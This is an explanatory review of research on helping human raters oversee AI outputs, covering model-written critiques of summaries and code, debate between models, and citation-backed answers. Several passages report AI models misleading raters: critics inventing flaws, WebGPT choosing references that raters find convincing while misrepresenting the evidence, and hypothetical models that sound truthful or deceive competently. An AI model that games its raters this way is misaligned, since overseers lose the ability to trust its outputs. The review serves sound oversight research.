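A critique gives the rater a list of alleged flaws to check, and developers hope that confirming a flaw takes less work than finding one. OpenAI ran the two main tests, on summaries in 2022 and on computer code in 2024. Critiques led people to report more real flaws in both tests, but the models also invented flaws. Neither test asked people to judge facts they would have had to look up.

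### A critic for summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained GPT-3-style models to criticize summaries. Each summary answered a request about one passage, such as "Summarize the story's setting". Paid labelers produced the training data in three rounds. In the first, they wrote requests and summaries. In the second, they critiqued summaries by a model trained on the first round's data. In the third, they judged whether critiques by a further-trained model were valid and helpful. The final model learned all these tasks by imitating the labelers, so it could write a critique and estimate how likely a person was to find it helpful.

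The model's critiques varied widely in quality. One summary said that Los Angeles was using a Navy hospital ship to move people away from coronavirus hotspots, and a critique correctly pointed out that the article made no such claim. Another critique of the same summary mentioned an inaccuracy without identifying it. For a summary of Mike Pompeo's views on human rights, all five critiques were about the spelling of "principals", and two of them proposed a new misspelling. The researchers made the model produce a critique even when an answer was perfect, which encourages it to invent flaws.

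In the experiment, raters listed as many flaws as they could find in a summary. Half worked alone, and the others saw up to eight critiques, sorted by the model's estimate of their helpfulness. They could copy any critique into their own list and edit it. The summaries came from the model, from a person doing the job honestly, or from a person who had planted a hard-to-detect flaw.

### More valid flaws and more invalid ones

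Raters who saw model-written critiques reported about 50% more flaws than unaided raters. They copied about as many flaws from the model as unaided raters found in total, so they added about half as many of their own. They edited 15.3% of the flaws they copied. In an earlier trial, raters found 0.74 flaws per answer unaided, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight, and took about six minutes in each case.

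Some of the copied flaws might not have been real. To check, Saunders and colleagues asked the people who wrote the misleading summaries to say what they had planted, then to judge whether raters had found it and whether each reported flaw was valid.

| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Raters found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Reported flaws that the author judged valid | 73% | 71% |
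| Valid flaws per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid flaws per summary (calculated) | about 0.23 | about 0.39 |

Saunders and colleagues describe the gain on planted flaws as 50%, but a rise from 27% to 45% is a gain of two thirds. The difference is about 2.5 times its standard error, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The share of reported flaws that were valid barely changed. Because raters reported more flaws overall, the number of invalid flaws per summary rose by about 70% on these figures, compared with 55% for valid ones. The difference between these two increases could easily be due to chance.

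The experiment did not measure a false-alarm rate, because every misleading summary contained a flaw and the other summaries had no gold labels. Raters found flaws in 54% of the model's summaries without critiques and 78% with them, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Some of the extra criticism was probably deserved, but Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one. Reports of minor flaws and omissions increased most, while reports of inaccuracies rose modestly.

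The researchers also tried attaching quotes from the passage or the summary to each critique. The quotes saved raters a little under a minute but did not help them find more flaws. Highlighting text that the critique shared with the passage saved almost as much time. Quotes helped new raters at Google DeepMind more, possibly because those raters didn't have the relevant document in front of them.

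### Training CriticGPT on planted bugs

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) applied the idea to code that ChatGPT had written for real requests. Its critic, CriticGPT, belongs to the GPT-4 family. Given a question and an answer, it quotes parts of the answer and comments on each. In one example, a user wanted a function that would open only files inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with those characters, and CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would pass the test. It also overstated the severity of several issues it flagged, including that the function opened files only for reading.

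To train a critic, people have to judge which critiques are good, and this is hard if nobody knows what is wrong with the code. The researchers therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers. The contractors explained each bug as if they had caught it in a review. To make the bugs harder to find, they also checked that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

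The same contractor then compared three model-written critiques of the altered code with their own explanation. They answered six questions about each critique on a scale from 1 to 7:

- Did it point out the inserted bug?
- Did it miss any clear and severe problems?
- Did it contain at least one nitpick?
- Did it contain at least one fake problem?
- How concise was it?
- How good was it overall, relative to the others?

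The researchers trained a reward model to predict such ratings, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that scored highly. They estimate that ordinary ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to miss as few inserted bugs as the trained critic.

Inserted bugs also helped the contractors agree with each other. They agreed far more often about whether a critique mentioned a known bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They often disagreed about the overall quality of two critiques of ordinary low-rated code, but agreed more when the code had an inserted bug with a description. Critics trained without inserted bugs performed much worse, which McAleese and colleagues attribute to this disagreement. In the summary experiment, people agreed on comparisons of critiques only about 75% of the time,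 no more often than on comparisons of the summaries themselves, so judging a critique is not always easier than judging the answer.

### People, critics and teams

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT against contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers for training. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each critique, and could run the code and consult manuals. In a third arrangement, contractors started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in and could delete, edit or add to them. Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

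The test used two kinds of bug. Contractors had planted some, and the others were ChatGPT's own mistakes, which a rater had already noticed during normal work. The planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to find. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of them than the contractors did, and contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time.

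On the natural bugs, the advantage was smaller:

| Natural bugs | Share of comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person | 62.8% |
| Person with CriticGPT against a person alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% |

The 95% margins of error are between four and six points, so all three advantages are statistically significant. The natural bugs may understate what a critic could add in practice, because the set contains only bugs people had already found, but the planted bugs favor CriticGPT, which trained mostly on bugs of that kind. Neither set matches the errors raters miss in ordinary work.

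Contractors using CriticGPT wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own. People working alone invented the fewest problems and models invented the most, with the teams in between. CriticGPT invented fewer than ChatGPT. Contractors commonly deleted some of the model's comments and kept others unchanged, but they added new ones less often, so their review reduced the number of invented problems without finding many more real ones.

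Every item in both sets contained a known bug, so the comparison shows how often a critic reports a nonexistent flaw in buggy code, but not how often it does so in correct code.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reported that people who use CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". That figure is how often another contractor preferred their critique to one written without it, not the share of their labels that improved. The announcement also acknowledges that trainers sometimes label answers wrongly after reading about a problem the critic invented, but it doesn't give a rate.

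### Force Sampling Beam Search

A critic that makes more complaints is likelier to mention the real bug and likelier to invent one. McAleese and colleagues control this trade-off with a method called Force Sampling Beam Search. It changes how the critic's output is chosen and needs no further training:

1. The program starts the critique with the mark that opens a quotation, which forces the critic to pick out part of the answer and comment on it. The critic writes four versions.
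2. The reward model scores the four versions, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program removes the ending from each of these two and adds another opening mark, which forces a further comment. The critic writes four continuations of each, making eight new critiques.
4. The program repeats the selection and continuation until it has completed four rounds. It now has 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques.
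5. From all 28, it picks the critique with the highest value of

reward-model score + λ × number of quoted passages

The number λ sets how much credit a critique gets for each extra comment. Suppose that the search has produced three critiques, with invented scores:

| Critique | Reward-model score | Total with λ = 0.1 | Total with λ = 0.2 | Total with λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 comments | 1.0 | **1.2** | 1.4 | 1.8 |
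| 4 comments | 0.7 | 1.1 | **1.5** | 2.3 |
| 6 comments | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.3 | **2.5** |

With a low λ, the program picks the short critique, in which the reward model presumably found the fewest doubtful comments. With a high λ, it picks a critique with a worse score but wider coverage. McAleese and colleagues used four settings, which averaged two, three, four and five comments per critique. Their main results with search use the setting that averages four.

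In signal detection terms, changing λ moves the threshold at which the critic reports a problem, while better training can improve its ability to tell real bugs from imaginary ones. Teams of people and CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than CriticGPT alone at the same rate of invented problems, whatever the value of λ, so human review improved this trade-off in a way that changing λ could not.

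Raising λ leaves raters fewer errors to find themselves but gives them more false leads to reject. McAleese and colleagues don't know which value of λ would train the best model, because they considered it too expensive to collect separate training data and train a separate model for each value.

### Rechecking answers rated "flawless"

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training data, mostly from tasks that did not involve code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critique reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the person said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

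The 24% applies only to answers that the critic had picked out, while the 6% applies to flawless-rated answers in general. If the critic picked out a quarter of the answers, 24% of that quarter would be 6% of the total. Raters using the critiques would then have found no more bad answers than by rating everything a second time, but with a quarter of the work. If the critic picked out half, they would have found twice as many bad answers.

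In the other 76% of cases, the reported problem was invented or too minor to change the rating much. The 24% figure depends on the judgment of people who had just read an argument against the answer, and there were no gold labels to show whether they were right. The audit is still the most relevant part of the CriticGPT work for factual accuracy, because it covers general questions and includes answers that may have no flaws. McAleese and colleagues found that ranking the tasks by the reward model's score for the critique raised the share of real problems and reduced the number of invented ones, so a developer with a limited budget could recheck the highest-scoring cases first.

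### When raters have to pick the right answer

Most of these results measure how many flaws people report, or how good their critiques seem to others. There is weaker evidence that critiques help people reach the right verdict, which matters more because a rater's label can be wrong even after a thorough critique.

McAleese and colleagues gave contractors pairs of solutions to difficult programming problems, one that passed its automatic tests and one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to say which was correct and could not run the code. Giving them critiques of both solutions made no significant difference to their accuracy. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, but only one critique of each solution. The critic was an early version without the search method and could not spot the bugs.

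Saunders and colleagues also began by asking raters to compare answers, and measured their accuracy against the consensus of five unaided people. Critiques written by people made raters more accurate. Critiques written by the model produced gains too small to distinguish from noise, and the team switched to counting flaws.

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) gave multiple-choice exam questions to 32 college graduates, most of them full-time annotators. The participants answered alone, then with two model-written answers to compare, then also with two critiques of those answers. The answers and critiques came from two sizes of Qwen2.5, a series of open models from Alibaba.

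| Exam and model | Person alone | With two answers | With answers and critiques | Model's own critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 47.7% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 61.7% |
| English reading, smaller model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 61.7% |

The last column shows how often the critiques themselves reached the right answer. People scored 5 to 9 points higher, so they were not just copying the critiques. But most of their improvement over working alone came from seeing the answers. The scores are consistent with a set of 64 questions, on which the critiques would have added two, one and five correct answers. Gains that small could be due to chance. When people also saw critiques of the critiques, their accuracy fell slightly in all three rows. The English questions came with the text to read and the mathematics problems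 contained everything needed to solve them, so nobody had to look up a fact.

### Newer critics for code

Code critics have improved a great deal since CriticGPT, which saw only a question and a short answer. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its coding model, GPT-5-Codex. This reviewer can search the whole code base and run the code. GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it was given those abilities.

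The team chose to miss some bugs so that the reviewer would make fewer false accusations, because developers ignore a noisy tool. It wants the reviewer to report a problem only if the expected benefit is positive:

P × S − V − (1 − P) × F > 0

P is the probability that the report is correct, S the cost that a correct report saves, V the cost of checking it and F the damage that a false report does. Rearranged, this means that a report is worthwhile when

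P > (V + F) / (S + F)

Suppose a missed bug would waste 20 minutes later, checking any report takes 2 minutes, and a false report does further harm equivalent to 4 lost minutes. The reviewer should then report anything with at least a 25% chance of being right. If checking takes 8 minutes, the threshold rises to 50%.

When OpenAI deployed the reviewer, code authors made changes in response to 52.7% of its comments. This suggests many comments were useful, but an author may make a harmless change to satisfy a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams may treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

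They argue against using the same critic for people and for automatic training. A critic that checks code during training can be oversensitive, since no person has to read its critiques. The critic with the best detection score may therefore not be the right choice for raters.

### What carries over to facts

A rater can check a critique of a summary against the passage, and a programmer can check a critique of code by reading or running the code. If a critique says that a chatbot gave the wrong year for a company's founding, the rater has to find a reliable source or else choose between the chatbot's confident statement and the critic's. The critique still helps, because the rater knows which fact to look up. But checking takes more effort, so a critic needs higher precision to be useful.

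Critics must also meet that standard on answers that are mostly accurate. For example, a hypothetical critic might object to 80% of inaccurate sentences and 10% of accurate ones. If 200 of 1,000 sentences are inaccurate, it makes 160 correct complaints and 80 false ones, so two thirds of its complaints are right. If only 50 are inaccurate, it makes 40 correct complaints and 95 false ones, so about 30% are right. With the illustrative figures above, complaints in the second case would still be worth reading if each took two minutes to check, but not if each took eight.

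The training method seems easier to transfer. Contractors could change a date or a name in an accurate answer and record the change, giving them a known error to check critiques against. This approach may have a weakness, since CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. A factual critic trained on altered dates might miss the half-truths that chatbots write.

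No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared raters judging factual answers with and without critiques from a current model. The nearest study, *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), used GPT-5 to find errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. After annotators, including medical professionals, students and AI researchers, had judged every section of the answers, GPT-5 reported errors in 389 sections where no annotator had. Medical experts and fact-checkers then judged 834 disputed sections before reading the comments from GPT-5 and the annotators.

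| Share of sections judged to contain an error | Medical experts | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| 592 sections that GPT-5 had flagged | 90% | 87% |
| 242 sections that GPT-5 had not flagged | 71% | 48% |

Experts found errors nearly everywhere, as the second row shows, so GPT-5's high precision in the first row is less impressive than it looks. Human annotators had already reported an error in most of the 242 other sections. When two experts judged the same section, both found an error 79% of the time and both found none 2% of the time, which is barely more agreement than chance would produce. Fact-checkers, who had to find published evidence, distinguished more sharply between the sections GPT-5 had flagged and those it had not. It is also unclear how much the comments influenced either group.

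GPT-5 missed 25% of the errors that the experts confirmed and 18% of those that the fact-checkers confirmed. The real share was probably higher, because most errors that neither GPT-5 nor any annotator noticed never reached the experts. A rater who assumed that everything GPT-5 didn't flag was accurate would have missed all the errors that GPT-5 missed. Studies that review only the errors a critic reports can't detect the ones it misses. In *Counsel* (2026), for instance, people checked critiques of AI agents' work only where a model had reported at least one error.

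A critique also influences which issues raters consider. In a small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated one research paper after reading the same model-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers gave it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The narrower range is what one would expect if people relied on the same list of flaws, but a single paper is weak evidence.

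Two related studies did not test critiques on raters. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants checked long answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4 by searching online, and one group also received the model's guidance on how to research its claims. The guidance gave no overall advantage, but it explained how to check the claims and did not list flaws. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built a critic called FENCE, which retrieves source documents and writes a critique of each claim. They used its feedback to train language models and did not test whether it helps people.

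Unlike CriticGPT, FENCE has access to sources, so a similar critic could show raters the evidence behind each complaint. An experiment with such a critic would need to include both accurate and inaccurate answers, and a comparison group that could search the web but saw no critique. Otherwise the results would not show whether raters had become better at recognizing errors or only more willing to report them.

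## Arguments for both answers

Critiques and explanations usually give the rater only one side of the argument. Developers can instead have a model argue for each possible answer and let the rater choose, as in the paired explanations from Si and colleagues and the debate condition at Google DeepMind. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a longer version called debate, in which two copies of a model defend opposite answers over several rounds and can attack each other's arguments. A person then decides which answer is right.

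Raters who see arguments for both answers have no single verdict to follow. If developers also reward each copy of the model for winning, false claims become risky, because the opponent gains by exposing them. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that this works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. A drawback is that raters no longer learn which answer the model would have given by itself, which is useful information if the model is usually right.

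### Stories that raters could consult

Parrish and her co-workers ran two early tests in which people wrote the arguments. One of them, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about texts that are mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, the researchers kept the right answer and a tempting wrong one. Fourteen freelance writers argued for assigned answers in up to 500 characters and attached one to three quotes from the story. Writers earned 10 cents each time a rater chose a right answer they had defended and 50 cents each time a rater chose a wrong one they had defended, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

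The 194 raters, recruited on Mechanical Turk, had 90 seconds per question and could look at the story. On about half of the questions, they scored 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% when they also had the quotes, and 71.7% when they had the quotes and the arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions. Raters were slightly more likely to choose an answer with a longer argument, although the arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long. Of 91 raters who answered a survey, 21 said they had mistrusted and ignored the arguments.

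The arguments might have failed because they did not respond to each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired ten writers to add rebuttals for a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They kept the best 16 of 32 raters and raised the time limit to five minutes. With arguments and rebuttals, raters answered 72.2% of questions correctly and 20.7% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. With the quotes alone, they answered 74.8% correctly and 17.5% wrongly. The difference was not significant, and it nearly vanished when the researchers changed the incentives to favor abstaining unless raters were at least 75% sure.

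### Stories that raters could not see

Michael and colleagues used hard questions from the same collection but did not let raters read the story. Raters' only evidence came from the debaters, who could quote up to 250 characters of the story in each 750-character turn. The software highlighted these quotes so that raters knew they were word for word. The same 19 people, mostly students from New York University's debating team, served as debaters and raters.

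After each round, the rater stated a probability for each answer and either stopped or paid a small penalty to continue. The final score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the rater gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the rater chose to continue. A well-calibrated rater who is 80% sure can expect a score of −0.72 before the penalty, and one who is 90% sure can expect −0.47. A round that raises confidence from 80% to 90% is therefore worth five times what it costs.

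For comparison, in other sessions a single adviser, whom the researchers call a consultant, argued for one answer, and the rater could ask questions. The adviser's answer was wrong half of the time. Raters were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after sessions with one adviser, and the debates were about a third shorter. The researchers added the single-adviser sessions only partway through data collection, so the two sets differ in more than their format.

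Raters made mistakes for different reasons after debates and with a single adviser. In 46% of the wrong judgments after debates, the debater with the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In a third, the rater had stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, which gave the debaters no chance to respond. With a single adviser, 52% of the errors came from the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence. Michael and colleagues expect the mistakes seen in debates to become rarer as debaters improve, but they expect better advisers to mislead raters more. They found no difference between the formats when GPT-4 argued in place of people.

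Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did find a difference with model debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They also hid the stories from the raters. GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023, wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and a second model picked the one it rated most persuasive. The debates had three rounds and at most 900 words, and a program marked every quote that matched the story exactly. The researchers recruited 30 raters and kept 21, chosen for their agreement with other raters and the quality of their explanations.

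These raters were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% after sessions with a single adviser, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. In earlier work on a wider set of hard questions, people who could read the stories scored 89%. Raters could comment between rounds in some debates, but this made little difference to their accuracy, according to the survey *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024).

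Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the debaters were, this time with models as judges. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, because the side with the right answer gained more from the added persuasiveness. When the judges heard from a single adviser instead, they became less accurate as the adviser became more persuasive.

The single adviser is a weak standard of comparison for ordinary rating work, because the researchers made it argue for the wrong answer half of the time, so a rater who always agreed with it would score 50%. Michael and colleagues chose this as a worst case, to represent a model that has learned to sound truthful without being so. A developer who trusts the model could do better than either format by having it answer the question directly. In the experiments with model judges, a model that could read the story and picked an answer itself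 was right 92.5% of the time, more often than the people who read the debates.

Much of debate's gain over a single adviser may come from hearing the second side, and little from the debaters' replies to each other. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tested this with a model as judge in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*.

| What the judge read | Easy questions | Hard questions |
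|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| One argument for each answer, no rebuttals | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate with rebuttals | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Adding the second argument accounts for nearly all of the gain on easy questions and about three fifths of it on hard ones. Judges were also equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates. People may use rebuttals better than this judge did, but the rebuttals in the second Parrish experiment did not help people either.

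### When raters know that the model is usually right

Raters of chatbot answers normally judge one model that has already answered and is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues studied that situation in *Confirmation bias*, telling participants that the model was usually but not always correct.

In their first experiment, 192 people from Prolific each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first judgment, talked to the model for as long as they liked and then answered again, without using the web. Half started by reading two arguments by the model, one for each option. The model is listed as a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 in the methods section but as GPT-4 in the introduction to the experiment. The researchers chose each person's questions so that the model, when asked directly, got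 three of the four right.

Talking to the model raised accuracy from 55% to 71%, but participants would have scored 75% by always accepting its direct answer. Final accuracy was 73% for participants who had read arguments for both answers and 69% for the others. Each group gave 384 answers, so the margin of error on that difference is about six points, and the researchers found no statistically significant benefit from reading the arguments.

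Reading arguments for both answers reduced deference to the model. The average shift in each group would take a participant who started undecided to 74% confidence in the model's answer with the arguments, and 83% without them. In an unplanned analysis, participants who read the arguments were more accurate on questions the model got wrong (p < .001), and the researchers found no corresponding loss on questions it got right. If the four-point difference in overall accuracy came entirely from the quarter of questions the model got wrong, the difference on those questions would be about 16 points.

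Participants overcame a wrong answer from the model in 72 of 192 cases. In 20 of these, the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, the participant had noticed the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several questions, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that these inconsistencies, like self-contradicting explanations, could disappear with a more consistent or competently deceptive model.

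The second experiment shows what can happen once raters have seen a verdict, though it did not offer them arguments for both answers. The 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions on similar subjects and stated their confidence before seeing GPT-4's answer, after seeing it, and after about 20 minutes of online research. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and participants were right on 73% to 74% after their research. On average, the research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened in a later group paid 15 dollars for each correct answer.

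Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favor information that fits existing beliefs. They suggest that participants became more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims, including true claims that did not settle the question. The study's design cannot rule out that the web pages pointed toward the wrong answers. Testing that would require a large group to research the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answer. Only ten people did so. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who saw GPT-4's answers.

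### What the people knew and the model didn't

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported more encouraging results. People who talked to a language model outperformed both unaided people and the model alone on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and on QuALITY, a set of reading questions. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the conversations, along with data from a replication. On the exam questions, participants who ended with the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended with a wrong one. In the replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. On the reading questions, the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy.

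Their interpretation is that participants answered the exam questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. That strategy can score higher than either the people or the model alone, even if no one evaluates the model's arguments. For example, using invented numbers, if people know 20% of the answers and the model is right on 70% of both those questions and the rest, together they score 76%, six points more than the model alone. If the model improves to 95%, the gain shrinks to one point, and it disappears if the model knows everything the people know.

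The evidence for this is indirect. Harder questions probably also lead to longer conversations, which would produce the same pattern even if participants had scrutinized every reply. The possibility still matters for any experiment in which people and a model together outperform the model alone, because the gain may come from what the people already knew and may shrink with the next model.

### Raters who already hold a view

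Some raters have a firm opinion before they read anything. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited people with mainstream or skeptical views on COVID-19 and had them judge factual claims about it with the help of either a debate or a single adviser. After quality checks, 448 sessions of each kind remained. Debate led to more accurate judgments in both groups and helped people with mainstream views more. When those people kept a wrong judgment, their confidence rose by 20.0% with a single adviser and by 9.9% with debate. Participants averaged 8.8 debates or 6.6 adviser sessions each, so the results come from far fewer people than the number of sessions suggests.

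The most recent study with human judges, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026), used ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life. It set up each group so that about half of the participants began with a false general belief about their subject. Each participant chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The debaters had no hidden text to draw on, and each wrote three turns of up to 100 words.

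Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate (p = .028) and changed from 51.3% to 48.8% after a session with a single adviser. The debate result is weaker than it looks because the nine-point gap between the final scores is only about 1.2 times its standard error, if the groups had 92 and 80 people, which would fit the percentages. The debate group also began well below 50%, perhaps partly by chance, and a group that starts low by chance tends to improve when asked again. The debate group's final score is not clearly better than guessing.

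Other findings concern how developers could use such judgments. Carro and colleagues pooled these participants with people who read the same kind of debate before a group discussion. Overall, 61.3% of the pool's judgments were right, but the figure was 75.0% for the 27.6% of judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. A majority vote among several people who had read a debate was right 62.5% of the time. Discussing the debate in a group afterwards did not improve accuracy.

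### Where debate helped

The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between raters who saw both sides and the comparison group.

| Experiment | Evidence raters could check themselves | Exact quotes | Comparison group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | The story, for 90 seconds | Yes | Same quotes, no arguments | −1.6 to −4.6 |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | The story, for up to 5 minutes | Yes | Same quotes, no arguments | −2.6 |
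| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | None | Yes | Single adviser | +10 |
| Khan and colleagues | None | Yes | Single adviser | +10 |
| *Confirmation bias*, first experiment | None | No | Conversation with the model only | +4, not significant |
| Carro and colleagues | None | No | Single adviser | +9, not significant |

Hiding the story seems to matter most, but the experiments that hid it also used a different comparison group. In the Parrish experiments, the comparison group saw the same quotes as the raters who saw arguments, so any gain had to come from the arguments. Michael, Khan and their colleagues found large gains over a comparison group that saw quotes chosen by one side. Debate may have helped there mainly because it showed raters evidence for both answers. Neither team tested this by including a group that saw both sides' quotes without the arguments.

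Raters who can search the web have less to gain from debaters who know more than they do. This may be one reason the debate condition at Google DeepMind, where raters could search, did no better than no aid.

Exact quotes stop the debater with the wrong answer from inventing evidence, as GPT-3.5 did in some of Si and colleagues' paired explanations. Quotes work especially well for a story, because both debaters have the complete text and one can quote the sentence that the other left out. On the web, a genuine quote can come from a bad page, and an opponent would have to find a better source and convince the rater that it is better.

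Length affects whether debate saves work. Khan's raters read at most 900 words instead of a story several times as long. A rater checking one date in a chatbot's answer may need only one sentence from a good source, so two arguments and their rebuttals would give them more to read. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which proposes an alternative to debate, also warns that people may be unable to follow longer debates, or to tell the truth from a sophisticated lie.

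Debate's usefulness also depends on how well a debater can defend the wrong answer. If the wrong answer has no plausible case, the rater will usually reject it, but a single good quote would probably have been enough. If the debater defending the wrong answer writes better, or its opponent overlooks the decisive evidence, the rater can judge less accurately than with no aid. Current models may also defend false answers weakly. Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to a consistent line because models trained to be truthful might otherwise argue for the same position.

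## Evidence and critiques supplied by the model being judged

A debater has a reason to expose an opponent's misleading quote, but most raters judge answers that no opponent has examined. The model that wrote the answer often also picks the supporting quotes, or a closely related model writes the critique. This costs little and saves the rater a search, but the quotes or critique may repeat the answer's mistakes. If a model's training data contained a wrong date, the model may write that date, cite a page that repeats it, and miss the error when asked for a critique.

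### Why matching errors weaken an aid

All the figures in this example are invented. A model writes 1,000 statements, of which 200 are wrong. A critic judges each statement and objects to those it considers wrong. It is mistaken about 20% of the statements, the same error rate as the model that wrote them. How much it helps a rater depends on whether the two models go wrong on the same statements. If both have an error rate of e and the correlation between their errors is r, the share of statements that both get wrong is

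e² + r·e(1 − e)

If the errors are independent (r = 0), both are wrong on 40 statements (4%). If the correlation is 0.6, both are wrong on 136 (13.6%). The table also includes a rater who finds half of the errors without help and correctly settles every objection the critic raises.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.6 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong statements that the critic accepts | 40 | 136 | 200 |
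| Wrong statements that it objects to | 160 | 64 | 0 |
| Accurate statements that it objects to | 160 | 64 | 0 |
| Errors the rater catches, checking the rest as carefully as before | 180 | 132 | 100 |
| Errors the rater catches, checking the rest half as well | 170 | 98 | 50 |

Without the critic, the rater catches 100 errors. The critic is 80% accurate in every column, and half of its objections are right in each of the first two columns, so measuring only accuracy and precision would not reveal the difference between those two. The last row describes a rater who checks less carefully when the critic has no objection. At a correlation of 0.6, this rater does slightly worse than with no critic.

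Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.6 between Sonnet and Gemini on material chosen to be hard for models. A critic from another company may therefore share many of the answering model's mistakes.

A model can catch some of its own mistakes on a second look, because recognizing a mistake is often easier than avoiding it. For example, CriticGPT found many bugs in code written by ChatGPT, a related model.

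### Quotes chosen by the answering model

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. The model could search Bing, follow links and save extracts from pages. It then wrote an answer from the extracts, which served as its references. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

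Raters compared two answers to the same question. For each answer, they read the references, rated how trustworthy the sources were, and marked how well the references supported each claim. They then chose the more useful answer overall, giving the most weight to whether it contained unsupported information. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Raters did not have to do their own research, which the researchers thought would be difficult and subjective. Even so, a comparison took about ten minutes, and two raters agreed 73% of the time.

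Nakano and colleagues used the overall preferences to train a reward model. Their best system wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one that the reward model scored highest, so any weakness in the raters' judgment of references could influence which answer it chose. The researchers acknowledge that this procedure encourages the model to pick references that raters will find convincing, even if they misrepresent the evidence as a whole. WebGPT tended to accept whatever a question assumed, which they saw as an early sign of the problem. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. They also warn that citations make answers look more authoritative, so people may rely on those answers too much.

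GopherCite, a DeepMind system, gave raters a narrower task. As Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, describe it, the model read pages from Google Search and produced an answer followed by one word-for-word quote. Raters saw the answer, the quote and the title of the page, and answered two questions about each response:

- Is the answer plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question in a conversation?
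- Is it supported, meaning that the quote is enough to convince the rater that the whole answer is true?

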